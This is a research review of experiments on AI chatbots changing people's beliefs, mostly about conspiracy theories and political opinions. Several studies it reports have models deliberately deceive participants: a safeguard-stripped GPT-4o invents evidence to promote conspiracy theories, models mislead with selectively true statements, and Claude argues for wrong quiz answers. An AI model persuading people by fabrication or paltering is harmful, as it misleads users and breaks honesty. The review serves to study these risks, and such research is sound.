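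Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief fell mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Among those whose belief had not changed, some complained that the AI gave no sources. Others said that they and the AI already agreed, although it had argued against them, so people's accounts of their own conversations are not always reliable.

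### Does it matter that the persuader is a machine?

The dialogues had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues combined Study 2 with the two 2024 experiments, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 beforehand. Each step up the scale went with an effect about 2 points larger. The effect was 10.7 points for people one standard deviation below average trust and 17.4 points for those one standard deviation above. If the relation is linear, people who rated their trust at 1 would still show an effect of about 7 points. Deference may explain a fair part of the change among people who trust AI, but something else must be changing the minds of those who don't.

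Boissin and colleagues ran a more direct test by introducing GPT-4o to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert." They also varied how human its style was. Neither change made a detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by about 5.

When the researchers later asked for comments, 45% of the expert group described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change was similar whether people thought they had talked to a person or an AI. Many participants dropped out, 48% in the expert group and 43% in the AI group, but counting them all as unmoved did not change the conclusion. The bigger problem is that an expert is also an authority, so someone inclined to defer could have deferred to either the expert or the AI.

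In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in Britain and the United States who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. They introduced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 either as an AI or as a human (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training), with the same instructions to the model in both cases. Among the 554 people in the final sample, belief fell 7.9 points more with the AI label and 13.8 points more with the human label than it did in a control chat about the fire department.

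The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have left more credulous people in that group, so the true advantage of the human label could be smaller. Even so, if the method relied on deference to machines, it should not work better when people don't know they are talking to one. The experiment also independently replicates the basic effect, since none of the 2024 researchers worked on it.

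People's view of a particular model can also matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants rated a model as less persuasive after the researchers gave them reason to see it as politically biased.

### Reflection without an argument

One study seems to count against the evidence explanation altogether. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, found that conspiracy beliefs weakened after a conversation with a chatbot that offered no facts. In *street epistemology*, one person asks another how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that route was, without debating the belief. The researchers told the chatbot, GPT-4, to ask questions one at a time, including what reservations the person had and how they would view contrary evidence. One participant, who thought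 Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered, traced the belief to "chatter" over the years and said that undeniable proof would change their mind.

Instead of talking with Chip, other participants wrote down either their reasons for believing the theory or their reservations about it. Belief weakened in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them.

However, the study had no group that simply rated the same theory twice. The researchers chose a theory that each person had rated at least 6 out of 10, so ratings could have fallen through regression to the mean. In a fourth group, people listed their reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their agreement fell by about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories. Meyer and colleagues take this to mean that conspiracy beliefs are as open to reflection as any others. Regression to the mean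 would produce the same pattern, and the study's design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Just the Facts* partly tests whether writing out one's reasons lowers belief. Participants who rated their theory before describing their evidence started at 82.5, and those who rated it afterward started at 80.5. Writing may have lowered belief by about 2 points, though the difference could be due to chance. Writing out reasons is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 11 to 15 points. Meyer and colleagues also found no significant change among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events, whereas the 2024 dialogues lowered belief even among people who endorsed nearly every theory on the list.

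### Moved by evidence, or good at judging it?

The dialogues in these experiments appear to change minds mainly by giving reasons and evidence that answer what the person has said. Trust in the source makes these arguments more effective, and the conversational format may add a little. This fits the view that the dialogues are rational persuasion but doesn't prove it, because evidence can change a person's mind even if they haven't judged it well. For example, a juror may convict because of a genuine forensic report but would also have convicted on a forged one.

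A standard dialogue in Study 2 contained more than 40 factual claims, and participants could have checked few of them as they read. When the model wrote that a horizontal rod held out the flag on the moon, most people had to take its word for it. Trust therefore matters even if the arguments are what change people's minds, because a fact persuades only those who believe it. Relying on what others say can be reasonable, since people learn most of what they know that way. The fact-check of the 2024 dialogues suggests that the model's claims were usually accurate, though participants had not seen that fact-check. Citing sources was one of the two strategies associated with larger changes in belief, but a citation that nobody looks up is more a sign of credibility than a reason to believe the claim.

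A better test of judgment is whether people respond differently when their theory has some truth in it, and there are hints that they do. Costello and colleagues had a web-searching model classify each theory. In Study 1, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 13.4 points among people whose theory was false or mostly false, compared with 11.0 points overall. Across both studies, 17 people who received evidence held theories about MK-Ultra, a real CIA program, and their average belief did not fall.

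Study 2 is less reassuring. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 14.0 points for false theories and 13.2 points overall. These figures imply a fall of roughly 11 points for the remaining theories, which the model had classed as partly true, plausible or too vague to check. Some of that fall may be reasonable, since a person can be far too sure of a half-truth. But if people were good at telling a strong case against their theory from a weak one, we would expect a smaller fall for these theories.

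The dialogues may work better on people who are more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, as one would expect if people were weighing reasons. About 12 days after one of the 2024 experiments, 623 participants answered questions about this disposition, called *actively open-minded thinking*. The effect of the dialogue had been 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness. The statistical support for this is weak, and people who had recently changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded because of it, though this is less likely given that the average score was about the same in the debunking and control groups. Even people one standard deviation below average showed an effect of about 12 points, so the dialogues do not depend on unusually open-minded participants.

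The strongest reason for caution is that these dialogues can also increase conspiracy beliefs, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found. Misleading evidence can evidently change minds too, and readers may have no way to tell that it is misleading.

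## Does the same method work for false claims?

Many people who value open debate hope that argument favors the truth, because whoever is right should have better arguments. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave a well-known version of this idea in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon," one that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. He considered violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries symmetric, because they work equally well for either side. For example, a tobacco company can respond to a health agency's film about a smoker with lung cancer by filming someone whose cancer came from asbestos. He argued that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence.

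Alexander limited this claim to debates where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he granted that this may never happen in real life. He added that a productive debate needs two people who have chosen to take part and who each accept that the other might be right. Even then, he expected debate to persuade people slowly and one at a time. In a follow-up essay, he asked whether debate might sometimes favor the wrong side. People can inherit a custom that works, such as an elaborate recipe for making a poisonous root safe to eat, without being able to defend any step of it.

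The debunking dialogues seemed to support the hope that truth prevails in argument, and to show that this need not take years. The theories were mostly false, the model's evidence was mostly accurate, and people changed their minds within minutes. But the model had argued only against the theories, so the results could not show whether it succeeded because it was right or because it was good at arguing. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand called the difference in persuasive power between true and false content a key open question.

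### When the theory was true

In the 2024 experiments, only 1.2% of participants, fewer than 30 people, named a theory that was correct, such as MK-Ultra. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points after the dialogue, compared with the control condition. The uncertainty range spanned more than 90 points, so a fall as large as the one for false theories would also fit the data.

Costello and colleagues also compared this group with everyone else and found a difference of about 21 points, with a range of 8 to 33. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because a difference between two groups can't normally be known more precisely than the effect in the smaller one. The narrower range probably depends on assuming that ratings vary as much among the few people with true theories as among the many with false ones. These figures also come from the original paper, which reported more participants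 than the corrected archive contains. Losing even two or three members of such a small group could change its estimate considerably.

A larger group would still leave the cause unclear. MK-Ultra is well documented, and GPT-4 Turbo may have conceded that it happened. In that case, belief didn't fall because the model didn't argue against it, and the result doesn't show whether people can resist a good argument for a false conclusion.

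### Arguing for and against

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. They wanted people whom a model could persuade in either direction, so they asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with reasons for and against it. A language model screened out people who sounded convinced either way. The researchers kept only those who rated the theory above 25 and below 75 on the usual scale.

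They then randomly assigned half of the participants to a model that argued against the theory and half to one that argued for it, which the researchers call *bunking*. People could send up to ten messages and typically sent four or five. In three of the four studies, the system prompts for the two sides differed only in the goal. The prompts told the model to build the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert, and persist if the conversation drifted. They also allowed it to invent evidence, whether it was bunking or debunking. The prompt in the 2024 debunking experiments did not mention invention.

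Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. This "jailbroken" model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The model immediately endorsed the theory, citing supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests that had found barium, aluminum and strontium in the air. It then described damage to health and the environment, and expressed sympathy for the participant's anger. By the end, the participant was calling for everyone to "stand up and help with change," and their confidence in the theory had risen to 99%.

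In Study 2, the researchers used standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It promoted the theories as readily as the jailbroken model had, and with similar success. The table shows these results and those of Study 3, in which the researchers told the model to be truthful. The accuracy scores come from a web-searching model that rated each factual claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). These scores and the Study 2 results are from the first version of the paper, which covered three studies.

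| Study | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | Accuracy when arguing for | Accuracy when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | about 12 | about 13 | 77 | 89 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 90 | 91 |

The first two studies count against the idea that argument reliably favors the truth. If people could easily tell good evidence from bad, the model should have had more trouble promoting theories that were mostly false than debunking them. Its claims were less accurate when it promoted a theory, but it was not detectably less persuasive. The debunking model was also allowed to invent claims, and it did so, or at least made many mistakes. In Study 1, about 10% of its claims scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with about 20% for the bunking model.

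A persuader also doesn't seem to need much evidence. Debunking worked after the Trump shooting, when little was known. But Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that when the model had facts about the gunman, as it did after the Kirk assassination, it relied heavily on them. If a model can persuade people of what is probably true with little evidence, it is less surprising that one can persuade them of something false.

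The symmetry is only approximate, though. None of the four studies had a control group that talked to the model about something else, so the rises and falls are before-and-after changes. In earlier experiments, ratings in control groups fell slightly without any argument. If ratings here would also have fallen by a point or two without any argument, the model was somewhat better at promoting theories than at refuting them. But the gap between the two groups, nearly 26 points in Study 1, is firmly established because participants were randomly assigned.

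The effects also varied by topic. For theories about the Kennedy assassination, the largest group the researchers singled out, the first version reports a rise in belief of 13.8 points and a fall of 14.3. For theories about US elections, belief rose by 13.6 points but fell by only 5.6, and the fall could have been due to chance. Only 56 people discussed elections, so this difference may mean little, though it fits the weak debunking results Hopkins and colleagues found on the same topic.

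In Study 1, bunking also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned, and debunking lowered it. In each of the first three studies, people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general responded less to debunking, relative to bunking. The people most important for a debunking campaign to reach may therefore be easier to move toward conspiracy beliefs than away from them.

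### Could participants tell?

In the first two studies, participants rated the bunking model more highly than the debunking one. In Study 1, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model, and found it more informative and more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. One possible reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the bunking model was agreeing with them.

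The July 2026 version of the paper contradicts itself about which model participants preferred. Its abstract and the results for Studies 1 and 2 show a preference for the bunking model, but a pooled analysis of conversations in which the model argued its assigned side shows a preference for the debunking model. Leaving out conversations where the model disobeyed can't explain the reversal in Study 1, because the model obeyed in at least 97% of conversations there. Both results could be right if participants in the later studies, who made up just over half of the total, preferred the debunking model about as strongly as participants in the first two preferred the bunking model. Alternatively, one of the analyses may contain an error. Until the researchers resolve the conflict, it is safer not to conclude that people prefer a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories.

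The evidence on perceived bias is more consistent. In both of the first two studies, participants saw the two models as about equally unbiased, although each was instructed to argue for one side. People talking to the bunking model evidently did not notice that it was more slanted than the debunking model.

Conversation may make errors harder to notice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong." Giving people a way to verify the answers seemed to restore some skepticism. Participants in the bunking studies had no such tool in the chat window and little time to check anything, since the typical conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three studies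 and almost ten in the fourth.

### Telling the model to be truthful

For Study 3, the researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence. They told standard GPT-4o to aim for both accuracy and persuasion, and that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments." Under this *truth constraint*, bunking became much less effective and raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0 points.

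The debunking model therefore lost little of its effect when it had to be accurate, while the bunking model lost more than half. This gives some support to a modified version of Alexander's argument, in which debate favors the truth if both sides have to be accurate. Accuracy may still make other kinds of persuasion less effective, and experiments on political issues have found a trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness.

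Much of the reduction came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead of for it. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then presented accurate information and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, slightly more than deliberate debunking did.

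In the first version of the paper, conversations under the truth constraint raised belief by 4.8 points on average. Since 15% of them lowered belief by 14.4 points, the other 85% must have raised it by about 8. The researchers describe the effect in these conversations as 67% smaller than in Study 2. But the effect in Study 2 was 12 points, and 8 is about 67% of 12, so they appear to have reported the remaining share of the effect as the reduction. On this calculation, the truth constraint reduced the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by only about a third when the model kept to its task.

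Another result is consistent with this reading. The researchers compared conversations in which the truthful model promoted the theory with debunking conversations in which it would have been willing to promote it. Promoting the theory had a weaker effect than debunking it, by 3.2 points (range 0.2 to 6.1). So truth had a small and uncertain advantage even when the model was willing to argue for the theory.

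The researchers did not preregister Study 3 separately, and they call its results exploratory. They also did not randomly assign people to Study 2 or Study 3, and the participants in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. This difference between the samples is unlikely to explain why bunking became so much weaker, because debunking worked about equally well in both. It is harder to tell which part of the new prompt mattered, because the researchers removed the permission to make things up and added the requirement to be truthful at the same time.

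When arguing for the same kinds of theories, GPT-4o scored 77 for accuracy without the truth constraint and 90 with it. Gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain all of the inaccurate claims in Study 2, because the model could avoid many of them when instructed to.

### Misleading people with true statements

The bunking model could still raise belief when nearly everything it said was accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or pair two true claims to imply a false one.

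A persuader could easily raise suspicions about the Kennedy assassination using only true statements. They could say that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. The committee relied heavily on a sound recording that seemed to capture a second gunman, but a panel of the National Academy of Sciences rejected that interpretation three years later. Someone who hears only about the committee's conclusion has good reason to become more suspicious.

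The bunking model also paltered in Studies 1 and 2, and most of what it said in all three studies was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations in each study, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points, respectively. In Study 1, these conversations were about as persuasive as the average one. The model persuaded people without many outright falsehoods, even when it was free to use them. These comparisons are not randomized, however, and some theories may be easier to support with true statements because they are closer to the truth.

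A fact-checker who examines claims one at a time will miss paltering, because each claim is true on its own. The fact-check of the 2024 debunking dialogues has the same weakness. It suggests that the model rarely made things up, but it doesn't show that the model mentioned the best evidence on the other side. The absence of political bias doesn't show this either, since a one-sided case against a conspiracy theory need not lean left or right.

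When a theory is plainly false, a one-sided selection of facts may do little harm, because it still leads people toward the truth. The harm is greater when the theory is partly true or unsettled. A model instructed to be accurate can still be one-sided, and in Study 3 the researchers still instructed the model to persuade successfully. They did not test an instruction to include the strongest evidence against the model's own side, which would have restricted paltering (misleading people with true statements) more directly.

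### Newer models

In Study 4, the researchers reused the prompts that allowed models to make things up and tested four newer models with their developers' default safeguards: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. Only GPT-5.2 largely refused to promote the theories.

GPT-5.2's refusals show that a company can train a model to resist this use, even though OpenAI's GPT-4o had complied freely. Greater capability doesn't produce this resistance by itself, since three models of the same generation behaved differently. One model's refusal offers limited protection, because someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can switch to another model. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 820 for the jailbroken GPT-4o in Study 1, so people had more claims to evaluate but little more ability to check them.

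All these results come from models that were told to mislead. Chatbots answering ordinary questions can behave differently. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, questioned popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Together with the bunking studies, this suggests that the main danger is hidden instructions from whoever runs the chatbot, rather than a general tendency of chatbots to promote falsehoods.

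### Can a correction undo it?

The researchers could not ethically leave participants with beliefs that a model had just talked them into, so after a bunking conversation they told participants that the AI might have used false or invented information and checked that they understood. Participants then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and the first model's secret instructions and corrected the false claims one by one.

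After the correction, belief in Study 1 fell by 17.7 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. New conspiracy beliefs are evidently not hard to reverse if the correction comes immediately.

Outside a study, people would rarely get such a thorough correction. Someone misled by a chatbot does not usually learn that it was instructed to deceive them, and nobody rebuts each claim minutes later. The disclosure may account for much of the correction's effect, because people who discover they were tricked have an obvious reason to discard what they heard. The studies can't separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the second conversation.

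The correction may not have fully undone the effect of the misleading conversation. In Study 1, belief fell by about 12 points among people who had only the debunking dialogue, roughly twice the overall drop among those who were misled and then corrected. But the corrective conversation aimed to correct particular claims rather than refute the theory, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

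Because the researchers had to correct every participant, it is also unknown how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The effects of debunking persist for weeks or months. If the effects of bunking faded within days, debunking would have a substantial advantage that these studies could not detect, but if they lasted equally long, the symmetry would be more worrying than ratings taken right after the conversation can show.

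### Believing without posting

A conspiracy theory spreads when people repeat it, so Study 4 also looked at what participants would say in public. Participants wrote one social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterward, and rated how likely they would be to share each. The researchers used five language models to score how strongly each post supported or opposed the theory, then multiplied this score by the likelihood of sharing, so that a strongly supportive post counted for little if its writer was very unlikely to share it.

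A conversation could change what people privately believed without an equal change in what they were willing to post publicly. Concern for reputation is a plausible reason, since a person who is 60% sure of a theory may not want their name attached to it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite earlier research by Altay and others, who found that sharing false news damages people's reputations.

This gap should slow the spread of beliefs that chatbots create, at least through social media. Researchers and companies that monitor public posts would also miss people who had changed their minds but kept quiet. The posts were hypothetical, though, and participants wrote them minutes after the conversation. They might speak more freely later, or among friends who already believe the theory.

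### What does being persuaded tell you?

Suppose a chatbot has argued for one side of a question, and you don't know whether its instructions were to argue for the accurate side or the inaccurate one. You can't check its claims, but your belief has changed a lot. The results of Study 1 can help you estimate how much the size of that change should reassure you.

Debunking and bunking had similar average effects in Study 1 but different patterns. Bunking more often produced small or moderate shifts, while debunking more often produced very large ones. Belief moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction in 16% of debunking conversations and 7% of bunking conversations. If debunking was the accurate side, a shift that large was 16/7, or about 2.3, times as likely when the model argued for the truth. Statisticians call this number a *likelihood ratio*, and use it to update the odds:

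odds after the shift = odds before the shift × likelihood ratio

If you thought the chatbot was equally likely to argue for either side, your odds were 1 to 1 before the conversation. They are now 2.3 to 1 that it argued for the accurate side, a probability of about 70%.

A person who starts at 50 and moves up by 40 points ends at 90, a confidence of 9 to 1, but the size of the shift supports odds of only 2.3 to 1. The rest of their confidence has to come from the arguments themselves, and it is justified only if they can judge those arguments well.

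A shift of average size is even weaker evidence that the persuader was arguing for the truth. The average shifts were 13.6 points for bunking and 12.1 for debunking, too close to tell the two apart. In the first version of the paper, shifts of at least 10 or 20 points were more common with bunking, so a moderate shift might even be slight evidence that the persuader was promoting a false claim.

The ratio of 2.3 treats debunking as the accurate side, which was right for about nine in ten theories. It applies to people who start out unsure and talk to a jailbroken GPT-4o that may invent evidence, and another model could produce a different ratio. The researchers examined the large shifts only after seeing the data. With about 546 people in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.6 to 3.3. The first version also reported 8% rather than 7% for bunking, which would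 make the ratio 2.

The calculation also depends on accuracy having caused the difference. In nearly all of these conversations, the accurate side was also the skeptical one, so it may be easier to talk people out of a conspiracy theory than into one. The scale could also contribute, because participants in the debunking group started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Anyone who started above 60 could not have risen by 40 points. A study in which the model argued for and against true theories as well as false ones could separate these explanations.

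The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one in four such chatbots argued for the accurate side, the odds before the conversation would be 1 to 3, and a 40-point shift would raise them only to about 0.8 to 1. The chatbot would still be more likely to have misled the user than to have told the truth. A user who can't see the system prompt has little basis for choosing between these starting odds.

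## What do experiments on political persuasion add?

When a chatbot argues about a conspiracy theory, one side is usually accurate, even if the user can't tell whether it's the chatbot's. Many political questions depend on values as well as facts, so neither side is the accurate one. For example, two people could agree on every fact about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, including how many jobs would disappear, and still vote differently because they disagree about whether better pay for some workers is worth lost work for others.

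The simplest defense of the debunking dialogues, that they corrected an error, isn't available for political persuasion. If a model persuades someone to support a higher minimum wage, nobody can show that the new opinion is right the way they can show that the moon landing happened, so anyone who thinks the influence was acceptable has to defend how the model persuaded the person.

### What makes a model persuasive about politics?

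Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues, balancing left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

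The table shows how many points each change added to a model's persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
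| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, but they differ in *post-training*, the later stage in which a company shapes how a model behaves. For the extra persuasion training, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o, and a group without much money or computing power could do the same.

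The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and appeals to the person's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

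The conspiracy dialogues showed no such pattern. This may be because a conspiracy belief often rests on a few pieces of evidence that a model can answer, while a political opinion depends on many considerations, so each new one can change it a little.

This result does not hold for every newer model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same fact-based instruction to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. GPT-5 increased the share of people who took its side by 20 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11 with the instruction to use information. GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with the instruction, though their gains in the first experiment were less than a percentage point. Models can evidently change political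 opinions by means other than facts.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Opinions changed more when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call a representative. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. But a chatbot may be more likely to urge action once someone has started to agree, so the change of mind could have come first.

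### The trade-off with accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a web-searching model to check 466,769 claims and found 81% of them more accurate than not. The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. This version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

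The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with these settings contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

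The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain why these models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Rand, who also worked on these experiments, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more factual claims eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If he is right, a model that stopped when it ran out of true claims would lose only the persuasive effect of the claims it left out.

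Even an accurate argument could still be unfair. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories showed that a model can mislead people with true statements, and it is harder to say which omissions are misleading on a political question.

### Two chatbots, two candidates

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a procedure much like that of the debunking dialogues. The conversation had three rounds, and the researchers told the model to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

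Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The larger effect was about four times that of the advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew a lot about both candidates. Consistent with this, the effect was also above 10 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people have firm views.

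As in the conspiracy experiments, the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. But Chen and colleagues caution that banning facts may make a model worse at arguing in general.

Both chatbots made mostly accurate claims and addressed what people said they cared about, yet they moved voters in opposite directions. They can't both have brought people closer to the better choice. So even when a model changes someone's mind with mostly true, relevant evidence, the new opinion may not be better founded. People accept one-sided argument in elections partly because the other side can reply, but in a private conversation with one chatbot, no one argues the other side.

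Giving both sides a chatbot would not necessarily make the contest even. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to be factual. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed this pattern. If a company required every claim to be accurate, the right-leaning chatbots would lose more of their claims. Whether that would be unfair depends on why the gap exists. The models may have less information about the evidence for right-leaning positions, or accurate evidence may be scarcer for the points those chatbots made. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

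### Are models more persuasive than people?

Chen and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots increased support for a pro-immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The difference may partly reflect length, since the video lasted no more than a minute and the chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer comparison, which used quiz questions instead of politics. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could compare honest with dishonest persuasion. Each of 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. While answering, most of them chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question,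 the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

People who worked alone got 70% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it less, to 78% and 62%. Claude's lead over humans was therefore larger when it was deceiving people (7 points) than when it was arguing for the right answers (4 points).

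Honest persuasion still had some advantage. Claude's dishonest arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points and its honest ones raised it by 12, but the dishonest arguments had far more answers to change, because people would have got most answers right without persuasion. Honest persuasion corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong, while dishonest persuasion made people get wrong about 22% of those they would have got right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that persuaders did better with true claims, though models gained less from arguing for the truth than humans did. The advantage of true claims appeared in conversations but not when people received only a hint, which suggests that discussion helps people notice a bad argument.

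A later experiment found that another model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than the humans overall but better at deceiving people. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment.

Claude's advantage in how often people chose the answer it argued for also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who stayed confident of a right answer despite Claude's arguments were less likely to follow it afterward, apparently because they had learned that it was unreliable. Voters have less chance to learn this, because they can tell that a persuader is wrong only on points they already know or can check.

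In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) again studied persuasion on British politics, this time comparing newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with stronger human persuaders. The humans included the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers who canvass for charities, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best persuaders in these groups could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

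The table shows how far each group changed opinions compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI changed them.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters spent eight hours in coaching, where they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

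The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters until the researchers held it to a similar length and speed, which made the two equally persuasive. Normally the AI replied within a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from making many more arguments than the debaters, not better ones. However, the researchers changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear how much each mattered.

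It is also unclear why more claims persuade people, and the answer affects whether this counts as rational persuasion. More claims may give people more reasons to consider, or a better chance of finding the one that matters to them. But people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering the claims on it. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. So even if people were considering each claim, they were not filtering out the false ones.

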